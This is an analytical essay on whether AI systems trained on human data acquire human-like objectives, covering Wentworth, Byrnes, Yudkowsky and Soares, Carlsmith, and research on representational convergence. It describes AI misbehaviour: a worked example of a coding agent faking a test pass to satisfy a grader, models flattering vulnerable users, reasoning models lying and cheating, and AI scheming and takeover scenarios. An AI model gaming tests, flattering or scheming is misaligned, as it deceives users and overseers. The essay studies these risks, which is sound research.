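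Even Davidad accepts that, as of 2026, models often try to deceive their users and don't robustly act on the concept. He compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but makes mistakes in an exam. The comparison may be too generous, because the student was trying to get the right answer, whereas a model that deceives someone may have been aiming at something else.

Wentworth also distinguishes having a concept from pursuing it in his own research plan. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he proposes to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then redirect the AI's search process towards it. The redirection would be unnecessary if the right concept automatically became the objective.

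### Two agents with the same knowledge

A small model shows why knowledge doesn't determine an objective. Let P(o | a) be the probability of outcome o if an agent carries out plan a, and let U(o) be how highly the agent scores that outcome. The agent chooses

a* = argmax over a of Σ P(o | a) · U(o).

Suppose that two coding agents have exactly the same P. Each has written a program that fails one of its tests, and each can either report the failure or fake a pass. They agree on the following invented probabilities:

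| Plan | Passes the grader | Helps the user |
|---|---|---|
| Report the failing test | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Fake a pass | 0.95 | 0.1 |

One agent, the helper, scores an outcome 1 if it helps the user and 0 otherwise. For the helper, reporting the failure has an expected score of 0.9 and faking the pass has 0.1, so it reports the failure. The other agent, the passer, scores an outcome 1 if it satisfies the grader. For the passer, reporting has an expected score of 0.2 and faking has 0.95, so it fakes the pass.

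The passer knows what "helping" means. Like the helper, it gives a fake a 0.1 chance of helping the user, and it could explain why. A probe would find the concept of helping in both agents, and their knowledge would score as identical on a measure of representational similarity. Altering the concept might change both agents' choices, since the passer could be using it to predict the grader's verdict.

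Most real systems would probably have mixed aims. If an agent puts weight w on passing and 1 − w on helping, reporting is worth 0.9 − 0.7w and faking is worth 0.1 + 0.85w, so the agent fakes the pass once w exceeds about 0.52. Two agents with weights of 0.5 and 0.55 would be nearly identical internally, but the first would report and the second would fake the pass.

More knowledge wouldn't make the agents act alike. If both discovered a fake that the grader was even less likely to catch, the passer would have a stronger reason to fake and the helper would still report the failure. With a better grader, one that passed 90% of honest reports and only 10% of fakes, both agents would report the failure, but for different reasons. Training on the original grader's verdict would favour the passer, which passes 95% of the time, compared with 20% for the helper.

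The example shows that shared concepts and different objectives can go together, but not how often they do. It also assumes that P and U are separate parts of the agent, which may be a poor description of a language model. Someone who agrees with Cannell could say that pretraining teaches a model to copy the choices of people who were mostly trying to help, so the model starts out more likely to have helping as an aim. But that is a claim about how training happens to work, and it needs its own evidence.

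### Drives that a bigger learner does not supply

In people, the equivalent of U would be the innate drives that Byrnes traces to the hypothalamus and brainstem. He calls these regions the "steering subsystem" and the regions that learn during life, including the cortex, the "learning subsystem". The steering subsystem makes it good to eat when hungry and bad to be in pain. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) adds social reactions and drives that he thinks underlie compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice.

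If he is right, making a network larger is like enlarging the cortex, because it improves learning but doesn't supply the drives. Anatomy offers some support for this. The cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons, but deeper structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, as one would expect if learning regions grow by repeating the same modules while steering regions grow by adding specialised parts.

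A developer who built a system along these lines would have to choose its drives. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes says that some drives, such as curiosity, may be essential for general intelligence, while others, such as an inborn drive to be kind to friends, probably aren't. He adds that a developer could include drives no animal has, such as a drive to predict stock prices. He therefore expects radically non-human motives unless people work to prevent them.

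Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that watching people isn't enough to make an intelligent system kind. He gives the example of a man called Ahmed queueing for ice cream. An observer can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that queueing will get it for him and that nobody minds, but won't want to join the queue without already liking ice cream. Knowing what others feel isn't enough either, since hunters and soldiers think about the minds of those they are about to kill. Most people do come to share some of the values they see in others, but Byrnes attributes this to an inborn motivation to fit in and follow norms.

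He made a related point in a discussion about raising an AI like a child. Suppose a system learns to predict video of a family home, and its designers also give it an internal hunger signal. It will learn to ignore the signal because the signal doesn't help it predict what it sees and hears. It will say "I'm hungry" when a person in the video would probably say it, regardless of its own hunger signal. The same home would therefore affect a child and this system very differently.

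Byrnes acknowledges that language models complicate his case. When the next letter in the pretraining text is "a", training makes the model more likely to *output* "a" in that context, so an observation turns directly into behaviour. He argues that this doesn't happen in people, who have separate machinery for predicting a sound and for moving their mouths. People imitate selectively, because they want to. Someone might take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, and avoid it if a person they despise does. A pretrained model imitates without any such motive, and Byrnes thinks it picks up human-like desires and habits along with the behaviour. He therefore finds it implausible that today's models are generally hiding ruthless schemes behind a pleasant manner.

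He illustrates his claim that current models' ability comes mostly from imitation with a partly made-up example of a difficult proof. A random network might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained one with probability 0.1%, and a model after reinforcement learning with probability 30%. On those numbers, pretraining accounts for about 156 doublings of the probability and later training for about 8. That supports his claim about ability, but it is less reassuring about objectives. If pretraining left the helper and the passer equally likely, a few doublings would be enough to make one much more likely than the other.

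Byrnes's case also has a gap, because he regards the workings of human social instincts as an unsolved problem. Part of the difficulty, in his view, is that genes can't directly specify learned concepts. Until someone works out how the instincts operate, nobody can say whether an AI would need a close copy of them or something much simpler.

### Mammalian emotions or culture

An older proposal gives culture a larger role. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) informally divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, it draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who described seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend largely on brain regions below the cortex. Much of what people call their values would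 then come from thinking and history building on these shared systems.

They imagine an AI with a mammalian core that analyses all of human literature and cinema, along with current events on the internet. Its values would gradually come to reflect the finer points of human society. They don't expect the same of an arbitrary AI. Following Bostrom, they hold that an AI as intelligent as a person could have goals that look completely arbitrary to us.

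It isn't entirely clear what Sarma and Hay mean by the mammalian core. Sometimes they present it as the AI's starting guess about what *people* value, which it refines by watching them, and sometimes as the AI's own motivation. An AI that knows about rage and grief could be useful, but one that has a rage system sounds much less appealing. A starting guess would also just be more knowledge, and the AI would still need a reason to act on that knowledge.

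The science behind the list is contested too. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, call the three-part division only one possible framing and want researchers to replicate the key findings on emotion. They note the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's suggestion that earlier work on inborn emotions may rest on questionable interpretations. She and others think people construct emotions largely through social inference. If so, the mammalian part of human values could be smaller than Sarma and Hay suppose.

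Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks human values come mainly from culture. In his account, they are mostly concepts in language, which the cortex learns by predicting what people say and do. Inborn rewards for food and safety are powerful, but they provide little guidance once a person is fed and safe. The person then asks "what should I do?", and the answer comes largely from their culture. The cortex also sends signals to the brain areas that evaluate rewards, so a learned concept such as fairness can become rewarding in itself. Reward can then spread to neighbouring concepts. Millidge thinks propaganda works this way, by repeating a new idea alongside ones the audience already likes.

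Millidge calls his account speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. It easily explains why people with much the same brainstem can grow up with opposed moral codes, and why a book or a conversation can change someone's values. Psychopathy is harder to explain. Psychopaths live in the same culture as everyone else, and according to Byrnes, psychologists who try to teach them to care about others only make them better at faking it. Millidge also says that children come to hold values partly because other people reward them for it. But praise can reward only a child who already cares about praise, and caring about praise looks like one of Byrnes's inborn drives.

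For AI, Millidge can answer that developers provide the reward directly and more consistently than any parent. He sees no need to recreate the brainstem. But he doesn't think value concepts alone are enough, because they carry little motivational force until rewards attach to them. He regards learning human value concepts as probably the easiest part of alignment, and getting reinforcement learning to target them as the most uncertain part.

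### What each account predicts as models grow

Wentworth's argument implies that better predictors will more clearly represent the things people care about. He makes an exception for systems with so much hardware that they can use concepts too large to fit in a human brain. But the problem with proxies that worries him should get worse with scale, because a more capable model is better at working out how the graders behave. That would shrink the middle ground he hoped for, where the data indicates human values but the model can't learn the rating process.

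Millidge is more hopeful. A small model may lack the right concepts, so training cannot target them. In a larger model they should be clearer and easier to reach with a few examples, at least up to some point. He noticed that ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump, and thought it unlikely that raters had covered that case directly. He took this as a sign that the model had extended a general attitude, much as people do. He also noted that odd prompts could still bypass such training, and worried that a superintelligent system might use concepts that our rewards would miss.

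On Sarma and Hay's account, growth adds cognition and a better grasp of culture, but a system without the mammalian part would have no particular reason to share our goals. With that part in place, a more intelligent system might resolve some of our conflicts. In their example, two friends disagree over Indian or Italian food because one wants spice and the other wants noodles, and a wiser adviser would suggest Thai, which offers both.

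Byrnes thinks size matters less than how a system gets its abilities. He expects more imitation of human text to preserve human-like behaviour, and more reinforcement learning on whether the system succeeds to erode it. He suspects the erosion has begun, because heavy users report that "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than the previous generation. If developers move to systems that don't imitate people at all, he expects no human-like kindness unless someone writes a reward function that produces it.

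An experiment would distinguish these views if it gave small and large models the same text and the same modest amount of training on human ratings, then tested them where the ratings conflict with users' interests. Millidge's account suggests that the larger models should serve users' interests more often, while Wentworth's concern about proxies suggests that they should follow the ratings. Byrnes would expect a bigger change from adding reinforcement learning than from adding parameters.

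## The case that learned objectives will be unlike human ones

Wentworth and Byrnes think that shared concepts don't determine an AI's objective. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make a more definite prediction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligent AI produced by anything like current methods would pursue something that looks pointless to us, and that humanity would die out as a side effect. They give their reasons mainly in chapter 4, *You Don't Get What You Train For*, and in a supplement on the book's website.

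### Many drives earn the same score

Training scores only a network's behaviour. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the supplement, training therefore tends to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily makes the behaviour more useful right away, even if doing so builds in drives nobody intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a squirrel. An animal that understood winter, hunger and mating could store nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes. But squirrels had to survive winters long before any of them could have made such a plan, so they evolved a crude compulsion to hoard instead. In a few studies, squirrels lost more than 70% of the nuts they hid, apparently because they forgot where they had put them. Beavers similarly plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

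They think flattery in language models is probably a drive of this kind. Training often rewarded models for flattering users, and the models now flatter even people at risk of psychosis, whom flattery harms. A model whose objective was its users' wellbeing would stop in such cases. But a model that had learned, in quite human terms, to make people like it would also flatter them, so the behaviour doesn't show which objective produces it.

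The strongest version of the argument applies even if the network's drives aren't crude. A network that plans far ahead could still end up like the helper or like the passer, because the training data often fit both. A great many other combinations of drives would also score well, and presumably only a small fraction of them resemble human motives. Unless something in training favours that fraction, the network will probably end up with a combination outside it. Cannell and Pope would say that human text does favour it, so their disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is mostly about whether training favours human-like motives.

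The book's argument also requires that some of these odd drives be dangerous. In a November 2025 essay, written shortly before he joined the AI developer Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the claim in chapter 5 that a large mixture of preferences is likely to include at least one that is open-ended, meaning that the AI could always satisfy it slightly better with more matter and energy. If each drive independently had a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one open-ended drive among n would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 92% for fifty drives but only 5% for one. Carlsmith points out that a network might end up with only one odd aim, such as some correlate of reward, and he finds no strong argument in the book for expecting many.

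### Predicting people without resembling them

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the argument from human text that learning to predict all sorts of people is different from being one person. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they compare a language model to someone shut in a box with trillions of example conversations between creatures that have more in common with a jellyfish than with the prisoner. The prisoner could learn what these creatures say when drunk without getting drunk, and what they say about betraying a friend without becoming a loyal friend.

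In the comparison, the prisoner already has a mind before the first conversation arrives. A network starts as random numbers, so it has no earlier character for its predictions to hide. Whatever drives it must come from learning to predict people or from later training. This makes the image of an alien behind a human mask less natural than it first seems, though it doesn't make the drives human.

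*Human Values Are Contingent* also offers a reason why human kindness might be hard to reproduce. It suggests that our ancestors, who needed to predict one another and had similar brains, used their own brains as a template. This may be why people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their toe. A language model has to predict people with machinery quite unlike theirs, so it may learn to do so without any similar reaction.

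Honesty may have a similar history. The human genome contains about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. It had no room for a complete guide to when lying helps, and our ancestors had to look honest before they were clever enough to know which lies were safe. Making people actually care about honesty was a simple solution. AI training adjusts every parameter directly, so it can store a huge number of separate conversational patterns and needs the simple solution less. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome.

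If this is right, scaling makes human-like objectives less likely, because a bigger network has more room for special cases. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training is somewhat biased toward simple solutions (Yudkowsky appealed to this bias in his 2016 reply to Alexander), but nobody in this exchange measures whether the bias is strong enough to produce real honesty.

They make what they call a wild guess that Llama contains an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns that overlap and interact. Llama has 126 layers with roughly four successive operations in each, so it can take only about 500 steps in a row before it has to output something. By August 2025 they thought newer models seemed less shallow, and "reasoning" models can take many more steps by building on their own earlier output. The guess is therefore weak evidence about later systems.

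They also don't think that developers could get human motives by training AIs in a simulated tribe. They say evolution would almost certainly produce different values if it started again from something like a jellyfish. Evolution also produced lions, which routinely kill other lions' cubs.

### Which concepts would overlap

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), suspects that this belief explains most of their disagreement. He considers the extreme case where natural abstraction fails so badly that human concepts have no faithful translation inside the AI. Nobody could then instruct the AI reliably, because it would have no concepts that matched the words. If it wanted to keep humans around, it would be using its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that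 fitted that concept and needed fewer resources. Wentworth gives 10–20% weight to Yudkowsky being basically right about this, and says that a 99% chance of doom would then be reasonable.

Yudkowsky's reply a day later was milder. He expects noticeable overlap in concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts to do with actions and what they make possible, and the least in concepts that depend partly on the system's own workings, such as "easy to understand", since what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. An AI may have nothing like effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them.

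Objectives fall mostly in the areas where Yudkowsky expects less overlap. They have to guide choices, so they tend to involve concepts of action, such as helping, permitting or interfering. Many human values also refer to mental states, including happiness, pain and the wish to control one's own future. Honesty does too, since an honest speaker says what they believe. Applying the concept to an AI therefore depends on whatever in the AI functions as belief. Yudkowsky says the same of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction or let people shut it down.

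Some objectives need only physical concepts. A participant in the discussion mentioned a robot that minimises the amount of blue in the universe. It could share our concept of blue exactly and still have an aim that no person has. So on the graded view, some objectives may involve only familiar concepts, but an AI is least likely to share the concepts needed for the objectives we would most like it to have.

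One objection is that an AI can learn about people's inner lives by observing them. A model that predicts complaints about textbooks, for example, will need to represent what people find difficult. Another participant expected human values to appear fairly explicitly inside any efficient predictor of human behaviour, much as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps to predict the mistakes students will make. But the participant saw little reason to expect the AI to share those values.

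So researchers could find value concepts in a model that closely match human ones without contradicting Yudkowsky's milder view. To test that view, they would need to compare the concepts a model uses to predict people with those that guide its own choices. For example, its representation of "this person is finding the task too hard" might be very human-like, while whatever makes the model give up on a task might be nothing like a feeling of difficulty. The 2024 exchange contains no measurements of either kind of concept.

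An AI that becomes capable by reading must share many of our concepts. Without access to them, it couldn't learn about electrons from our books, because it wouldn't understand the books. It would have to rebuild science through its own experiments, which would take a long time. This is a good argument against the extreme position that an AI would have no access to human concepts, but the milder view allows for shared concepts.

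Participants also asked how much difference is too much, since two people's concepts differ as well. They agreed it was a matter of degree, but nobody proposed a threshold. Yudkowsky guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth concerned another question. He doubts that current training can reliably make an AI pursue any chosen target, even if the AI has a suitable concept of it. Wentworth shares this doubt and puts his hopes in other methods.

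### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on human evolution as a precedent, whereas Hubinger and colleagues offered it only as an evocative analogy. Selection for reproduction produced people who want other things, such as sweet food. Sweetness was a good guide to nutrition until people acquired new options, such as the Oreos and Doritos Soares mentions on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He says a "technological upgrade" turned a small gap between what people pursued and what had helped them into a large one, and he expects the helpfulness of current AIs to break down similarly.

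*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the step to serious misalignment "barely justified". It asks why AIs should have bizarre preferences when nearly all organisms have normal ones, since people like ice cream and not jet fuel. Yudkowsky could reply, as he did in 2016, that we judge what is bizarre by human standards. Still, ice cream is quite close to the sugary and fatty foods that once helped people survive. The evolutionary precedent shows that a learned objective can drift from what selection favoured, but it's a poor guide to how far.

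Quintin Pope thinks evolution is no guide to what AI training will produce, because the comparison conflates evolution with learning. Evolution changes genomes over generations, while learning changes a brain within one lifetime. Assuming two learning updates a second and twenty years per generation, he estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each one evolution makes. Evolution shapes the learning system and its innate rewards but doesn't supervise what each brain learns, whereas AI training directly adjusts the network that will be used.

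The junk-food example compares two learners trained in different surroundings, so it doesn't show that a single trained system will change its behaviour when its surroundings change. The example is usually told as if humans trained on the savannah and then behaved badly when deployed among supermarkets, but Pope points out that nobody alive today trained on the savannah. A modern child learns among supermarkets, with ice cream as one of the rewards. To repeat evolution's result, Pope says, developers would have to build a second learner inside the first, give it rewards that don't refer to human values, let it do billions of times more learning than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised.

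He seems right about the supermarkets, but one reply shows that the problem can return in another form. It accepts learning within a lifetime as the better comparison and uses the example of a designer called Ev, who wants humans to have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm and must then choose their innate drives. If she can detect only things like sweetness, she will get people who care about sweetness. A gap between what a designer wants and what the reward detects can therefore arise without evolution, though developers can try to narrow it by improving the reward.

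Yudkowsky and Soares also agree that training and evolution are very different, and they think the differences make human-like honesty *less* likely. Pope's reply therefore removes much of the support that evolution seemed to give their prediction, but the argument about ambiguous training data remains.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes a closer comparison. Breeders, unlike nature, look for the trait they want and choose which animals reproduce. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that if smart, friendly people carefully and continuously bred for friendliness, the process might not break down until far beyond current human abilities. A breeder can still mistake an animal that is gentle only around its owner for one that is gentle in general, but can test the animal elsewhere. Carlsmith notes that evolution involved no such tests,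 although some simple ones would have shown that early humans didn't value reproductive fitness for its own sake.

Carlsmith's other objection is that language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean during pretraining, before most of the training that shapes their behaviour as assistants. Early humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't have made them care about it directly. This is a strong reply to the squirrel story, which depends on the animal needing to hoard before it could understand why. It's less effective against the worry about ambiguous data, because pretraining also gives a model the concept of telling people what they want to hear. Carlsmith claims only that having the right concepts early makes them more likely to structure a model's motives.

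He calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, whether or not any human has those motives. Wanting to maximise the number of paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would count. Even under this broad definition, he finds it plausible that current methods produce motives that aren't human-like. He mentions transcripts from an OpenAI study in which a model considering whether to cheat kept returning to phrases like "disclaim marinade", though he admits it's unclear what to make of them. He also thinks that anyone who treats such oddities as evidence should give as much weight to the many cases in which models behave sensibly in unfamiliar situations.

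### Do unlike-human motives imply disaster?

Carlsmith's main argument grants that the motives are strange. In a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith sets out the book's case roughly as follows:

1. Current techniques will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most like is almost worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over and create that world.
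4. So if people build one with these techniques, it will.

He sees this as a new version of an older argument, that an AI's values must be *exactly* right because pursuing slightly wrong values hard enough would have terrible results. He accepts the argument for an AI with unlimited power to shape the future. But he doesn't think anyone should build such an AI, and observes that one with perfect values would also have reasons to take over. He would rather aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

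Strange motives are more tolerable in such an AI. Image classifiers, for example, can mistake a subtly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do. They evidently don't recognise things as we do, yet they usually label ordinary new photographs correctly. By analogy, an AI whose motives are unlike a human's will behave oddly on *some* inputs. For this to cause a disaster, the odd behaviour must occur where the AI has a real opportunity to do harm, and it must take the form of seeking power. Carlsmith thinks the book mostly skips these two steps.

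He also imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI isn't automatically dangerous, since two people can disagree about whether some far-fetched case counts as lying and both be trustworthy in practice. He suspects that small differences matter less when an agent uses a concept to rule out actions than when it tries to maximise it, just as they matter less for recognising a cat than for producing the most cat-like image possible. An honest person uses honesty to rule out actions. They refuse to tell a lie now even if this will lead them to tell five later, because they aren't trying to minimise the total number of lies.

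The classifier analogy works only under fairly demanding conditions. People must score the AI's behaviour accurately, which becomes harder as its work becomes harder to check. The AI must also not be scheming, meaning behaving well in tests to mislead its developers. An image classifier never does this, but Carlsmith is very worried that an AI might. When he wrote, he knew of no model that had reasoned that its ideal world was worthless to humans and that it should therefore scheme to take over, but he said this could change fast.

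The real situations also must not differ too much from the ones in training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to constantly face radically new situations, because its intelligence gives it more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid the largest jumps by increasing an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then testing it extensively at that fixed level before giving it more freedom. He compares this to getting to know a simulated human brain before trusting it with something important, and not giving it an intelligence-enhancing drug on the day it starts. He agrees that developers might have no chance to do this if AI abilities rose very suddenly.

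An error rate that is acceptable for a classifier may be far too high for a powerful agent. If AIs refused dangerous options 99.9% of the time and met 10,000 of them, they would still take about ten. Carlsmith says the standard must be radically higher, but he doesn't think that every failure would be fatal. An AI with some interest in taking over the world could still decide against it because it might be difficult and risky. AIs that hadn't gone rogue could also help deal with those that had. Relying on their help assumes that failures are scattered, but copies of one model share the same motives, so an input that makes one of them misbehave might affect many others.

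A questioner at the talk raised what may be the hardest problem for the analogy. A classifier applies what it has learned to the picture it's given, but a capable agent may search through a vast number of plans for reaching a goal, and it will tend to find some that its rules against harmful action miss. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason for concern. His answer is to make the rules broad and strong enough, and to limit the AI's opportunities. But he notes that the same problem would arise for an AI whose rules matched human moral ideals perfectly, if it had a long-term goal and enough ways of taking over. Making an AI's motives more human-like therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent the problem.

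## Whether larger models converge on the same representations

The second step of the scale-based argument is that scale pushes different learners towards the same internal solutions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version of this claim. It proposes that as networks grow and learn from more data and more tasks, their representations approach a single statistical model of the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same events, and a network trained on either gradually learns to represent the events themselves.

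According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the work began in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when larger networks were clearly improving at many tasks but nobody was sure why. The hypothesis is close to Wentworth's idea of natural abstraction, but it makes a claim about existing networks that researchers can test by measuring them.

### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues' first reason for expecting convergence is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A network that only has to tell cats from cars could rely on fur or on wheels. If it must also identify breeds, judge distances and predict movement, far fewer representations would work. Predicting text involves many tasks, because different passages require grammar, arithmetic or knowledge of people.

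Size matters because small networks may be unable to reach the best solution and can end up with different approximations of it, whereas large ones could all reach it. But a large network could also fit the data in many needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues think a bias towards simple solutions prevents this and gets stronger as networks grow.

They also prove convergence for an idealised case. Imagine a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under certain conditions, the best it can do is to make the similarity of observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

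log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing them together. If a and b each turn up 1% of the time, and together 0.1% of the time, they occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, and their similarity is log 10, or about 2.3. These probabilities belong to the events themselves, so a network that sees the events as pictures and one that reads about them should arrive at the same similarities.

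Colour is a small real example. Huh and colleagues worked out which colours tend to appear near each other in photographs, and separately took the representations of 20 colour words from language models. Both gave roughly the same layout of colours, which resembled a standard layout designed to match human perception.

The proof assumes that every observation records its event completely, but captions and photographs don't. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two networks can become only as similar as the information shared between their data allows. This limit may be especially relevant to values, since many things people care about are easy to write down but hard to photograph.

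Other theoretical work suggests that good performance alone doesn't ensure convergence. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simple kind of network that can converge perfectly, but finds that most of the solutions with the lowest possible loss don't share a representation. Convergence therefore depends on something in training that selects the solutions that do.

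Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, ran a related experiment with simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. When they trained the networks by plain gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting parameters, none of 48 pairs agreed closely on which items were similar, however much data the networks had. When they added a penalty on large parameters, which favours simpler solutions, the pairs agreed reliably once the networks had about 4,000 examples or more. This supports the idea that simplicity matters, and suggests that more data can't always replace it. But in more realistic image networks, all 96 pairs agreed on which items were similar without the penalty, contrary to the team's prediction, so the simple networks are only a rough guide to more realistic ones.

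### Two measures of similarity

Researchers can't compare two networks unit by unit, because the twelfth unit in one has no particular connection with the twelfth unit in the other. They can compare how each network arranges the same set of items. Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest neighbours. For each item i, let N_A(i) be the k items that network A represents most similarly to i, and let N_B(i) be the same for network B. With n items, the score is

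(1/n) · Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

the average share of an item's neighbours that the two networks have in common. A score of 1 means that they agree on every neighbour.

In an invented example with k = 2, an image model sees photographs of five things and a language model reads their names. The language model puts "dog" near "sledge" because the words often occur together.

| Item | Image model's neighbours | Language model's neighbours | Share in common |
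|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | wolf, dog | 1 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | wolf, sledge | 0.5 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Sledge | car, wolf | dog, car | 0.5 |
| Car | sledge, wolf | sledge, dog | 0.5 |

The score is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7, only 0.2 above the 0.5 that unrelated models would score on average. A model that chose neighbours at random would be right about each one with probability k/(n − 1), which is 2/4 here.

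The other common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the similarities between all pairs of items. Let K_ij be how similar network A makes items i and j, and L_ij how similar network B makes them, after subtracting averages so that only relative similarity counts. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij · L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²),

where each sum runs over all i and j. The result is 1 if the two tables of similarities are identical apart from their overall scale.

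CKA is more demanding than comparing nearest neighbours in one respect, because two models can give every item the same neighbours but place unrelated items at different distances. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend towards convergence, even among models of the same kind. They switched to nearest neighbours partly because they doubted that the exact similarity between, say, an orange and Bill Gates matters much. That doubt is reasonable, but they raised it after CKA had given a disappointing result.

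### How similar the models were

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs. Models that did well on more of the 19 test tasks represented the photographs more similarly. However, 49 of the 78 had the same small design but were trained on different collections of images, some synthetic. The weaker models may therefore have differed partly because their training images were so different.

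Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by showing the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and giving the language models the captions. They calculated the neighbour score (k = 10) for the layers that matched best. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models, although most of the vision models had never been trained on captions.

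The highest score in this comparison was about 0.16, meaning that the models shared, on average, between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 (10/1,023), so the agreement is real, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

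### Why larger models can score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of values a layer uses to represent an item. If there are many more values than items, random patterns hardly overlap. In both networks, each item then looks similar to itself and about equally unlike every other item, so the networks' tables of similarities look alike. The chance level of CKA grows roughly with the number of values divided by the number of items, a ratio that ranged from about 0.2 to 8 in the comparisons Gröger and colleagues examined. The chance level of the neighbour score is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width.

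Depth has a similar effect, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600. Even if all the scores are noise, the highest of 1,600 will tend to be higher than the highest of 144.

Null calibration corrects for both effects:

1. Calculate the score s for the real pairing, in which each image goes with its own caption.
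2. Shuffle the captions so that the pairing is meaningless, and calculate the score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0), which is 0 for anything at or below the threshold and 1 for perfect agreement.

If the original study reported the best match among all layers, each shuffle must also search all the layers and take the best match.

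The five-item example fails this test. Of the 120 ways to pair the language model's items with the image model's, 24 score at least 0.7. The threshold is 0.9, so the calibrated score is 0. With five items, a score that looks high is no evidence that the two models have anything in common.

### Which trends survive calibration

Gröger and colleagues recalculated the similarity of 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 images and captions. Before calibration, CKA rose steadily with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced the correlation to 0.45, and other measures that use the whole arrangement behaved similarly, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85.

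Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but find little evidence that the overall arrangement converges. The models also don't agree on how close neighbouring items are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

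*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it connects all n items with the n − 1 links that give the shortest total length, then counts how many links two models share. After calibration, agreement on these links also grew with ability. It weakened when the models also had to agree on the links' lengths, and the same happened with neighbours. According to the paper, models converge on which things are related but much less on the distances between them.

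Their stricter tests heavily penalize even small differences in distance, though. They weight each shared link by exp(−|log(d_A / d_B)| / τ), where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two models and τ now sets the tolerance for disagreement. At their middle setting, τ = 0.01, a 10% difference in length reduces the link's weight to less than one ten-thousandth. Two models whose distances agree quite well by ordinary standards could therefore score close to zero.

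Shi and colleagues also found that the new global measure mostly reflects local agreement. The shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and in their tests these made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that larger models shared more of them.

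They also questioned whether calibration had shown that global convergence disappears, because of how the best-matching layers are chosen. With shuffled captions, the best match tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best with the real captions.

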